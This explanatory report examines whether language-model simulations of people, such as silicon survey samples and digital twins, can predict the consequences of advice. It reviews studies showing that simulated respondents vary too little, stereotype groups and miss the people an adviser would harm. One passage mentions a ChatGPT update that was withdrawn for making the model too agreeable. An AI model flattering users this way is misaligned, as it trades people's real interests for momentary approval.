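# Can language-model simulations of people predict the consequences of following advice?

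## What a simulation of advice has to predict

Researchers and companies use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to simulate people. They give a model a description of a person and a question or situation, then treat its reply as that person's response. They mostly do this to forecast what people will say in a survey or choose in an experiment. Forecasting the consequences of advice requires predicting more steps, because a person has to accept the advice and act on it before it can do any good or harm.

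Suppose a developer has built an AI adviser for people with high blood pressure. Before any real patient hears its advice, the developer tests it on ten thousand patients played by a *simulator*, which is a language model together with the prompts and procedure that make it play people. Some simulated patients argue with the advice, others agree but then forget their tablets, and a few misread the dose. If the simulation is accurate, the developer can count the harms, fix the adviser and test it again without putting real patients at risk.

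The American pharmacy company CVS Health (2026) has built simulated customers from 2.9 million responses by more than 400,000 participants. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes testing reminder schedules, educational material and benefit designs on simulated patients before paying for pilots, in the hope of getting more people to take their medicine. The simulated patients also weighed what mattered to them in a pharmacy, and trust ranked near the top. But in the reminder tests, the company reports looking for a stronger *intent* to refill a prescription. Patients who intend to refill a prescription may still not take the medicine, and taking it may not lower their blood pressure. CVS Health still relies on live studies for high-stakes choices.

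Developers of AI assistants have their own reasons to want such a tool. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought such guidance in roughly 6% of sampled conversations, most often about health and careers. Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts how people acted afterwards or what they would have done without the advice. After withdrawing a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, instead of measuring only whether users liked an answer in the moment.

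Simulated people seem to offer a way to predict those later effects. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran ten AI models through 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. They want developers to be able to anticipate effects on people, but they score how the assistant behaves in the conversation rather than those effects. The choice of measure matters more in training, because a developer who trains an assistant on simulated users needs a number for how much each reply helped the simulated person, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out. That number is often a guess at satisfaction, which can rise while people end up worse off. For this reason, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants on simulated hindsight instead.

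Investors have put a good deal of money into simulating people. Simile, which supplies CVS Health's technology, closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). By the end of July it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026), a statement from one of Simile's main investors, lists Deloitte, Wealthfront and Gallup among the customers that simulate outcomes before changing anything in the real world. A rival, Aaru, raised money in late 2025 at a headline valuation of up to $1 billion, though Daily Research News Online's *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru* (2025) reports that different investors paid different prices. Simile advertises accuracy of 85–99%, which means little without knowing what it is a percentage of, and the figures are the company's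 own, as Dina (2026) notes in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*.

### From advice to outcome

Take one person, *i*, and one piece of advice, *a*. The person might do any of several things after hearing it, including nothing. The value of giving the advice to that person is the outcome to expect from each possible action, weighted by how likely the person is to take it:

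> V(i, a) = sum over actions x of [ P(i does x after hearing a) × E(outcome for i if i does x) ]

The consequence of the advice is the difference it makes:

> consequence of a for i = V(i, a) − V(i, no advice)

Suppose taking the tablets is worth 2 points to a patient on some health scale, and not taking them is worth 0. The patient takes them with probability 0.5 without a reminder and 0.6 with one. The expected value is 1.0 without the reminder and 1.2 with it, so the consequence of the reminder is 0.2. A simulator could predict the 0.6 perfectly and the developer still wouldn't know what the reminder achieved, because most of that probability was there without it. Small errors in predicting behaviour also become large errors in predicting consequences. If the simulator predicts 0.7 with the reminder instead of 0.6, the forecast benefit doubles to 0.4.

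The formula assumes that advice affects people only by changing what they do. This is usually accurate enough, but a frightening warning can make someone miserable without changing their actions. In such cases, the outcome term has to depend on the advice as well as the action.

Averaged over a population, the consequence is a *treatment effect*, the difference that a message, a piece of advice or another intervention makes compared with not receiving it. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person at the same time, so experimenters randomly assign people to a treatment group or a control group and compare the averages. *Social Science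 Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes this procedure for the simple case of a text or video followed by questions about attitudes. The comparison gives the average effect but not the effect on any particular patient, so a simulator's forecasts for individuals are much harder to check than its forecast for the group.

To estimate the term P(i does x after hearing a), a simulator has to predict several things. It has to represent the *person* accurately, including circumstances the person would never think to mention. It has to predict the *conversation*, since a patient who doesn't tell the adviser about a second medicine will receive different advice. It then has to predict whether the advice produces a *change of mind*, whether that leads to a *choice*, and whether the choice leads to *action*, since people often fail to do what they have chosen to do. *Adherence*, which is whether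 a person does what the advice recommends, belongs to the action stage. The formula's other term is the *outcome*, which depends on bodies, markets and employers at least as much as on psychology.

*Effects on others* are missing from the formula because it treats people one at a time. An adviser that sends one driver down a quiet back road saves that driver ten minutes, but if it sends everyone that way, the drivers slow each other down.

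Researchers have mostly worked on one link at a time. Lisa Argyle and colleagues began with survey answers, and the economist John Horton began with economic choices. The 2023 town of 25 "generative agents" simulated how people affect one another. Success at one link doesn't ensure success at the next. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on simulated users for training AI agents, argues that a simulator can produce a realistic next message without producing a realistic whole conversation, and that neither ensures the conversation ends as it would with a human being.

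### How a correct average can hide harm

Suppose 1,000 people receive some advice and 750 follow it. Of those 750, 675 (90%) gain 2 points of well-being each and 75 (10%) lose 10 each. The net gain is 1,350 − 750 = 600 points, or an average of 0.8 per person who followed the advice. A simulator that predicts a gain of exactly 0.8 for each of them would get the average right but miss all 75 people whom the advice harmed. A developer looking at its output would see a small benefit for everyone who followed the advice and would release the adviser.

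A simulation that repeats the *typical* complier 750 times does worse. The typical complier gains 2 points, so the forecast total is 1,500 points. This is a realistic worry because language models are good at simulating typical people.

Here the developer needs the simulation to predict *heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between people in what they believe, choose and do, and in how the same advice affects them. If the adviser could recognise the 75 in advance and steer them away, the total gain would rise from 600 points to 1,350. No plausible improvement in the adviser's wording would achieve as much.

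It also matters which people comply. Suppose that 100 of the original 1,000 people are vulnerable and would lose 10 points by following the advice, while everyone else would gain 2. If vulnerable people comply at the same 75% rate as the rest, the net benefit is 600 points, as above. But if all 100 comply, perhaps because they are the most worried and eager for guidance, and the total number of compliers stays at 750, then 650 people gain 1,300 points and 100 people lose 1,000. The net benefit falls to 300 points, even though the overall compliance rate and the effect of complying on each person are unchanged. A simulator can therefore predict both average adherence and the average effect correctly but still get the consequence wrong if it misses how adherence and effect are correlated across people.

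### Four scores that disagree

The computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes measuring public opinion, where it is unclear what the true value is, from predicting something that can be counted later. Predicting the consequences of advice is mostly the second kind of task, because outcomes such as missed refills and hospital visits can be counted. A simulator of advice therefore doesn't need to resemble a human mind internally, as long as it gets the counts right for the right people. But Recht (2026) also notes in *Frontiers in Making up People* that simulated people within a demographic category tend to give the same answer, and a single score can easily hide this.

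Four scores recur in this literature. The *error of the mean* is the average simulated answer minus the average human answer. *Individual accuracy* compares each person with their simulated counterpart. It is calculated by dividing the average absolute difference between their answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a counterpart who answers 6 where the human answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The *standard-deviation ratio* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A value below 1 means that the simulated people are too alike. The *across-person correlation* measures how well the simulated answers to one question track which real people score high or low.

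Imagine five people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and four simulators that try to match them:

| Simulated answers | Error of the mean | Individual accuracy | Standard-deviation ratio | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | undefined |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

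The simulator that always answers 3 gets the mean exactly right and has an accuracy of 0.70, which looks respectable, even though it contains no information about any individual. Reversing everyone's answers still gives exactly the right mean and spread. The only simulator that gets the mean wrong has the highest individual accuracy in the table.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real data when it compared people with their digital twins, which are simulations of specific, real individuals built from their own earlier answers. Individual accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for answers drawn at random, and the across-person correlation was only about 0.20. The paper also gives an example in which two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. One simulator answers 3 for both, and another answers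 3 and 5. Both simulators are off by one point per person, so their accuracy is identical, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

For advice, the correlation and the spread deserve more attention than they usually get, because the other scores don't reveal the 75 harmed people. But all four scores in this form describe answers, and a treatment effect is a difference between answers. A simulator that places everyone one point too high, both with and without the advice, still gets the effect exactly right. A simulator may also match people well before they hear the advice but badly mispredict their response to it.

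### How a model plays a person

A language model needs little beyond the ability to predict text to play a person. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict how text continues from enormous quantities of news, fiction, code and forum arguments. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that predicting dialogue well requires some understanding of the people speaking, so an accurate enough model has to simulate them. Developers then train the model further so that it mostly speaks as one character, a knowledgeable and helpful assistant.

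A *persona prompt* is the text that specifies which person the model should play. It can be anything from a few demographic facts to a full interview. A short prompt such as "You are a 30-year-old man", an example from Lin and colleagues, fits millions of people, and the model fills in the rest as it goes along. The experimenter then asks a question, or lets an adviser begin the conversation, records the model's reply as the person's, and moves on to the next persona.

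Written text may carry information about behaviour as well as opinion. People write about the diets they abandoned and the side effects that made them stop a medicine, and published trials report how many patients dropped out. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned something about who gives up and when. But the written record is a skewed sample of what people do. Hardly anyone posts about forgetting a tablet, and the reasons people give for their actions aren't always the real ones. Training the model to be an assistant may add another bias. Jacy Anthis, a researcher whom Miller interviewed, lists among the known faults of these models a tendency to give answers that seem helpful whether or not they are accurate. A simulated patient with that tendency would follow advice more faithfully than real patients do.

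Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify a subtler difficulty with simulating advice. In ordinary text, the kind of advice people receive is correlated with the kind of people they are, because serious athletes seek out technical coaching and sedentary people mostly don't. A model trained on that text can therefore infer what a person is like from the advice they are given. Lin and colleagues imagine two AI health coaches, one technical and one general, each talking to the same simulated 30-year-old man. The model may start to simulate a committed athlete when the coach is technical, and someone who rarely exercises when the coach is general. If the man then reports being happier with the general coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have changed the man into someone easier to please.

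In a randomised trial, who the participants are is fixed before they receive the treatment, but in a simulation the treatment can change who the simulated people are. The difference between the two groups is then not the effect of the advice. Lin and colleagues looked for such changes by asking simulated people about traits that no conversation could alter, such as their race, and checking whether the answers differed between treatments. They found evidence of such changes in several major families of models. Adding the traits that matter for the experiment to the persona prompt reduced the bias, while adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

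## Simulated survey samples and the spread of opinion

Much of the testing of simulated people has used surveys, which take little compute to simulate and come with decades of real answers for comparison. A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated respondents meant to represent a population in a survey. A simulator that understates how much people's opinions differ will probably also understate how much their reactions to an adviser differ.

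### Making a silicon sample

The researcher first chooses whom to simulate, and can take the profiles from an existing survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated one respondent for each of 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey. Without such a survey, the researcher can draw profiles at random from a group's known demographic make-up, as Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) did in *Random Silicon Sampling*.

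Each profile then becomes a persona prompt. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) turned 20 facts about each respondent to the European Social Survey into sentences such as "I am female" and joined them into a paragraph. Bafna and colleagues wrote much longer prompts that included each person's answers to 258 earlier questions.

The wording of a question can change how models rank countries. Most of Wang's questions gave the answer scale as numbers without labels, such as 0–10. On some questions whose scale ran in the opposite direction from the others, the models ranked countries backwards. They stopped doing so once the prompt described the ends of the scale in words.

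Most researchers ask a simulated respondent each question in a separate session, so that one answer can't influence the next. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared this with asking for all of a respondent's answers in a single reply, simulating each of 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times. Using a single reply cut the cost from about $604 to $302 and the running time from 335 hours to 50, and the answers resembled the human ones at least as closely.

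A researcher can also ask the model what share of a group would choose each answer, without simulating individuals, or take the shares from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible replies. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that these probabilities came within about 2 percentage points of the human share on a question about medical debt but were far off on some others. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models describe a group's opinions better than they role-play people who hold them. A list of shares is of limited use for testing an adviser, because the adviser needs a simulated person to talk to.

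Finally, the researcher weights the responses, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample's mix of ages, regions and other traits matches the population's. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 500 people from each of 28 European Social Survey countries. That suited their purpose, but an unweighted average of their sample would count a small country as heavily as a large one. Weighting corrects only the sample's mix, so if the simulator gets a group's answers wrong, giving that group more weight makes the total worse.

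### From GPT-3 to the Pew test

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. Simulated and real vote choices correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, according to the research summary *AI-generated survey data*, although the method failed for political independents. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle's team compared patterns across the sample and acknowledged that it had not checked whether individuals matched.

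Criticism followed in the same year, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, more educated and more liberal Americans. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, then had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt the personas of real respondents and rate its feelings towards social and political groups. The simulated ratings varied too little, and 48% of the statistical relationships between traits and feelings were wrong, some of them with the opposite sign.

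Those models are now several generations old, so the criticisms needed a fresh test. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls and concluded that they do a poor job. The errors were especially large for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

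Exaggerated differences between groups and near-universal answers both appear if the simulator makes each group too uniform. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support some policy. If 95% of simulated Democrats and 5% of simulated Republicans support it, the simulator has turned a 20-point gap into a 90-point gap. On another question, where 70% of both groups say yes, nearly all the simulated people might say yes.

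Pew polls real people, and the American company Verasight, which has reported similar failures, sells surveys of real people. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a Verasight comparison in which the models' estimates for two political questions differed from the real population shares by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of the human respondents did. "Don't know" is an example of a *minority response*, an answer or reaction that only a small share of people give, whatever group they belong to.

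Companies that sell simulated respondents have had better results. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a test of one such company, Electric Twin, on topics such as shopping habits and British support for Ukraine. On most questions, its simulated respondents fell within the same range as real ones. These results could be consistent with the less favorable ones, because errors in different groups can cancel in the total. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, overall approval of Donald Trump was off by only about four points, while opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents was off by roughly 15 on average. Totals can also be inaccurate. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls missed the margins by more than same-day polling averages did.

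### A baseline without a language model

A simulator is only worth using if it beats what a researcher could do without it, which can be very simple. Wang simulated 685 people in each of 30 European countries and asked them 42 questions about trust, politics, health, religion and other subjects. When the persona prompt held only three demographic facts, the simulated ranking of countries did not correlate with the real one (median correlation −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more facts about the person did not consistently raise it further. The models' answers seem to have been based on general information about each country, and details about the individual changed them little.

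Wang then estimated each country's answers by averaging those of its neighbours, as one might guess Norway's trust in parliament from Sweden's and Finland's. These averages were closer to the true levels than the estimates from any version of the simulator, and they ranked the countries about as well.

The neighbours' answers have a considerable advantage because they are real data from the same survey. Wang's two models are also very small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models might well have done better. Even so, few published tests of simulators include a baseline like this, and many would look less impressive if they did. For advice, the equivalent baseline would be the result of an earlier trial of similar advice in a similar population.

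Within countries, the simulated answers also barely tracked which people scored high and which scored low, though the experiment was large enough to detect a pooled correlation of 0.02.

### How much of the spread survives

Two studies from the summer of 2026 have findings that seem to conflict on how much simulation narrows the spread of opinion. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the demographic profiles of their Singaporean participants and asked it 27 questions about immigration and morality. The simulated answers were less spread out than the human ones on every question. Their standard deviation was about a quarter of the human one, and since variance is the standard deviation squared, their variance was about 6% of the human variance.

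Ku and colleagues found much milder compression in Taiwan. They gave three openly available models each voter's answers to 28 questions and had the models predict that voter's answers to 14 others. The standard-deviation ratio averaged 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67 for the three models. (Ku and colleagues call this a variance ratio, but their formula divides standard deviations.) A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, had a ratio of 0.72 after training on about 960 people from the same survey.

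The models and the questions differ between the two studies, but much of the disagreement probably comes from what the prompts contained. The variance of a set of answers has two parts:

> total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within a profile

A simulator that always gave the exact average answer for each profile would reproduce all of the variance between profiles and none of the variance within them. If the profile explains a share R² of the variance in people's answers, the simulator's standard-deviation ratio is √R². The ratio would be about 0.25 with demographic facts that explain 6% of the variance, and about 0.71 with answers to 28 related questions that explain half of it. The same simulator would therefore look badly compressed in a study that used only the demographic facts and fairly lifelike in one that used the related answers. Ku and colleagues' statistical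 baselines follow this pattern. A regression that used only demographic facts had a ratio of 0.38, about half that of the random forest, which also used the earlier answers.

Ku and colleagues gave the models another advantage by stating in the prompts what share of the whole population chose each answer. Those shares show how much people disagree before the model simulates anyone. Nobody has them for advice that no one has heard yet, so the figure of 0.85 is a poor guide to how well a simulator would do with a new adviser.

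Beating a random forest on spread is also less impressive than it sounds. A random forest is designed to minimise errors, so it tends to make safe guesses and can be expected to vary less than people do. It was also more accurate, getting 58% of answers exactly right against 52% for the best language model. The average ratios also hide large differences between questions. One model's ratio was 0.32 on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country. The same model's ratio was 1.24 on independence from China or unification with it, which means its simulated voters disagreed more than real ones. But the language models averaged only 23% of individual answers right on that question, against 56% for the random forest, so their varied answers were mostly assigned to the wrong people.

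Other recent measurements mostly fall between those of these two studies. Bafna and colleagues simulated Baltimore residents using GPT-4.1 and very long prompts. The average variance was 0.06 for simulated residents and 0.10 for real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a standard-deviation ratio of about 0.77. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports median ratios from 0.24 to 0.59 for the models it audits.

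Suchecki and Florès show why even a high ratio can mislead. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 Europeans, each based on a real respondent's background and personal values, and asked 15 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation in the answers these profiles could explain. In the table below, 1 is the total variance of the real answers. The models' values in the last two columns are approximate and derived from the shares that Suchecki and Florès report.

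| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The Gemini sample has a standard-deviation ratio of about 0.94 and would pass most checks of spread. But simulated people with different profiles differ much more than their real counterparts do, and simulated people with the same profile differ much less. The example of the Democrats and Republicans above reflects this pattern. For advice, the missing variation within profiles matters more than the excess variation between them, because it includes everyone who reacts differently from other people of the same description.

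### Matching answers without matching people

A simulated sample can match the real spread of answers on every question and still combine those answers unrealistically. Suppose that half of a group of patients trust their doctor, and that the same half take their tablets regularly. A simulator could produce a sample in which half trust the doctor but skip their tablets, and the rest distrust the doctor but take them. Both questions would still come out at 50%, but no simulated patient would have the same combination of answers as a real one.

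Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that catches this, which they call the respondent coverage gap. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of those distances, which puts the focus on the people whom the simulation covers worst while ignoring a few extreme cases. Then they divide by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest *other* real person:

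> coverage gap = (95th-percentile distance from real people to the nearest simulated person) / (95th-percentile distance from real people to the nearest other real person)

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample of the same size would. Higher values mean some real people have no simulated counterpart nearby.

Kumagae and Kaneko compared six language models with two simple statistical generators on two surveys of Americans. The *independent-answers* baseline draws each answer separately, in proportion to how often real people gave it, so a simulated respondent's answers fit together only by chance. The *copula* baseline also accounts for which pairs of answers tend to go together. It draws a set of correlated random numbers for each respondent, then converts each number into an answer so that the overall distribution of answers to each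 question matches the real proportions.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Randomly assembled sets of opinions covered real Americans better than any of the six language models did. The comparison favored these baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both of them to the same people they then used for scoring. The baselines show what is possible with data on the population, but nobody could build them without that data. The six models were also mostly small and ran with little or no reasoning. Some models matched or slightly beat the independent-answers baseline when they were larger, reasoned more or had a full record of the person's earlier answers, but none beat the copula baseline.

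Kumagae and Kaneko also adjusted the simulated answers so that each question had the right share of respondents giving each answer. On the World Values Survey, this lowered the models' scores to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent answers but still much worse than the copula. Wrong shares therefore explain part of the gap, and wrong combinations of answers explain much of the rest. Some models, such as Llama 3.3, produced respondents clustered too closely around typical profiles, while others, such as Qwen 3.5 on the election survey, produced respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

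Lam and colleagues found a related problem in Singapore when they mapped which answers the same people tend to give together. The simulated map looked little like the human one, although the simulated averages were moderately accurate. In the European data, Suchecki and Florès calculated that human answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and simulated answers along about five.

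Combinations of traits matter for advice because they determine who gets hurt. In the earlier example, the benefit halved when the vulnerable people were also the most eager to comply.

### When the average is a better guess

Language models simulate groups no better than they simulate individuals. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics including health, employment and crime. The study grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

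A model can do this badly even when it correctly predicts which way a group leans. Suppose 45% of people without a degree and 55% of graduates say they trust hospitals, and the overall average is 50%. A model that estimates 30% and 70% has the direction right but is off by 15 points for each group, while using the average for both would be off by only 5. The models that Ratto tested exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differ most. They also distorted the same group in different ways, so developers have no standard correction to apply.

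The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto also found that on some questions the models erased real differences in people's access to services and other parts of their lived experience. This is especially a problem for simulating advice, because whether "see your doctor" is useful advice often depends on whether someone can see a doctor this month.

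Bafna and colleagues' results in Baltimore look more favourable. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey went out, so the model could not have seen the answers. It ranked the questions well by how much city and suburban residents would differ (a rank correlation of 0.88), and fairly well by how much Black and White residents would differ (0.68). It failed for conservatives and liberals (0.08), but they differed so little on these local questions that even two random halves of the human sample produced only weakly similar rankings.

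These findings are compatible with Ratto's, because ranking questions by the size of a gap is easier than estimating each group's answer. Bafna and colleagues also gave the model far more information about each person. But their model still made an error related to living conditions. It predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, when they actually kept them open slightly longer. Bafna and colleagues suggest that access to air conditioning may be the reason.

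Simulations probably represent small groups less accurately than these studies show. *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns that its measurements may understate the flattening of small groups and of people who belong to several groups at once, because surveys include too few of them to check. Peng and colleagues also found stereotyping in digital twins, as one of five distortions, so the problem isn't confined to short demographic prompts.

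### Why simulated people are too alike

Suchecki and Florès think that a language model given a persona estimates what such a person would typically think. In their view, researchers who use silicon samples are wrong to treat each response as a draw from the many people who fit the description. When they ran the same personas repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the profile leaves unexplained.

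The language models also make poor use of the profiles. A statistical model fitted to the same profiles can predict real people's answers with a correlation of about 0.44, while the two language models managed 0.28 and 0.26. They relied too heavily on a few cues, usually the ones closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential cue from the prompt, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. If the same thing happens with advice, a model told to simulate an anxious patient will make that patient respond anxiously to everything.

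Assistant training may contribute to the compressed spread of opinion. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs less diverse, but they stress that this finding doesn't prove such training caused the compression in their own data. Ku and colleagues tested the question more directly by removing the safety training from their open models. The effect varied greatly between model families, which makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to safety training.

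Models probably also stereotype because much of the text they learn from describes groups from the outside. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson showed in 2025 that a model told to adopt an identity can reproduce how outsiders portray a group instead of how its members answer. If the model has little other information about the people it simulates, it will then give every member of the group the same opinion, taken from outsiders' portrayals.

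### Attempts to restore the variety

The simplest remedy is a longer persona prompt. By the arithmetic above, more detail should increase the spread *between* simulated people. Suchecki and Florès warn that the added detail may only make the answers more predictable, without restoring the part of each person that no profile captures. Running each persona many times does little, for the reason Suchecki and Florès found.

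Training on real survey answers helps somewhat more. In Bafna and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 could not reliably predict which new questions would divide people most, with a rank correlation of 0.31. Further training on the 2025 survey raised the correlation to 0.44, but the simulated residents still agreed with one another too much. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* describes a similar result with simulated philosophers, whose opinions were too closely correlated. Training on preferred answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. The paper tries to make personas more varied by giving them underlying predispositions, without using any respondent-level data.

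Other researchers use a small human sample to correct the simulated one, an approach that *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) discusses as pilot anchoring and rectification. This is probably the most dependable way to get the averages right, but Kumagae and Kaneko's adjustment showed that correcting the answers to each question leaves many combinations of answers wrong. When researchers have real data from a similar population, *Probable but Not Valid* recommends fitting a copula to that data instead.

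### People who react in unusual ways

A simulator that modestly understates how much people's reactions vary can miss most of the people a developer is looking for, those the advice would harm. Suppose reactions to some advice follow a bell curve, and the advice harms anyone whose reaction is at least 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. In a population of 10,000, that is 668 people. The table shows how many a simulator would find if it got the average reaction exactly right but understated the spread.

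| Standard-deviation ratio | People harmed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | 668 |
| 0.85 | 388 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

The published ratios describe survey answers, and simulated reactions to advice could be more or less compressed. If they are compressed about as much, a simulator with one of the worst published ratios would make the advice look safe for everyone. Simulating a million people instead of ten thousand would hardly help because, as *Probable but Not Valid* points out, a model's error is a bias, so it doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the usual margins of error don't include it.

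How serious this is depends on why the person is unusual. Some people react badly for a reason a persona prompt can state, such as kidney disease, a night job or a violent partner. A developer who thinks of the reason can write it into the prompts, and the model may then simulate the reaction reasonably well, or even exaggerate it. The developer still needs real data to know how common such people are and which other traits they tend to have.

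Other people have ordinary profiles but still react badly. In Suchecki and Florès's data, even profiles that included personal values left about four-fifths of the differences between people unexplained, and simulators reproduce this unexplained part worst. A developer still has to ask or observe real patients to learn how many will stop taking a medicine for reasons nobody thought to record.

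## Digital twins of particular people

A developer can use a simulated population to estimate how many patients will refuse a tablet. But an adviser talks to one patient at a time, and the right advice depends on the patient. If a digital twin can predict how a particular person would respond, a developer could test advice on it before that person receives the advice. Digital twins add little to an ordinary silicon sample if they only reproduce what people of the same age and education tend to say.

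### How to build a twin

A digital twin is usually a general-purpose language model with a very long persona prompt containing the person's own words or answers. Researchers differ mainly over what to include in the prompt.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked 99 scripted questions aloud, starting with the person's life story, and added about 82 follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The script came from researchers outside the team, so it was not written to suit the later tests.

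Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, relies on questionnaires instead. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and background, in four sessions totaling about 145 minutes. Each person's answers take up about 128,000 characters in a prompt, although a summary one-tenth as long works about as well.

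### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues' participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they answered it again, because people often contradict their own earlier answers and a twin can hardly be blamed for failing to predict that. The paper has changed a good deal since 2024. Its fourth version, from November 2026, runs the twins on Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. It gives these results:

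| What the model had to go on | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% |
| No personal information | about 57% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The same person, two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

(The 57% is derived from agreement rates that Park and colleagues report for 200 of the participants.)

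Many descriptions of the study, earlier titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, give a figure of 85%, which comes from its first version. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* explains that the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. In the fourth version, the equivalent figure is 88% for twins built from interviews and 92% for those that also had survey answers. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, since five demographic facts score 77% on the same scale and random guessing scores about 44%.

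A twin can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 80% of occasions and no on the rest. Their answers on two occasions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says yes would match them 80% of the time. A twin at 92% of human consistency may therefore fall more than 8% short of the best possible accuracy.

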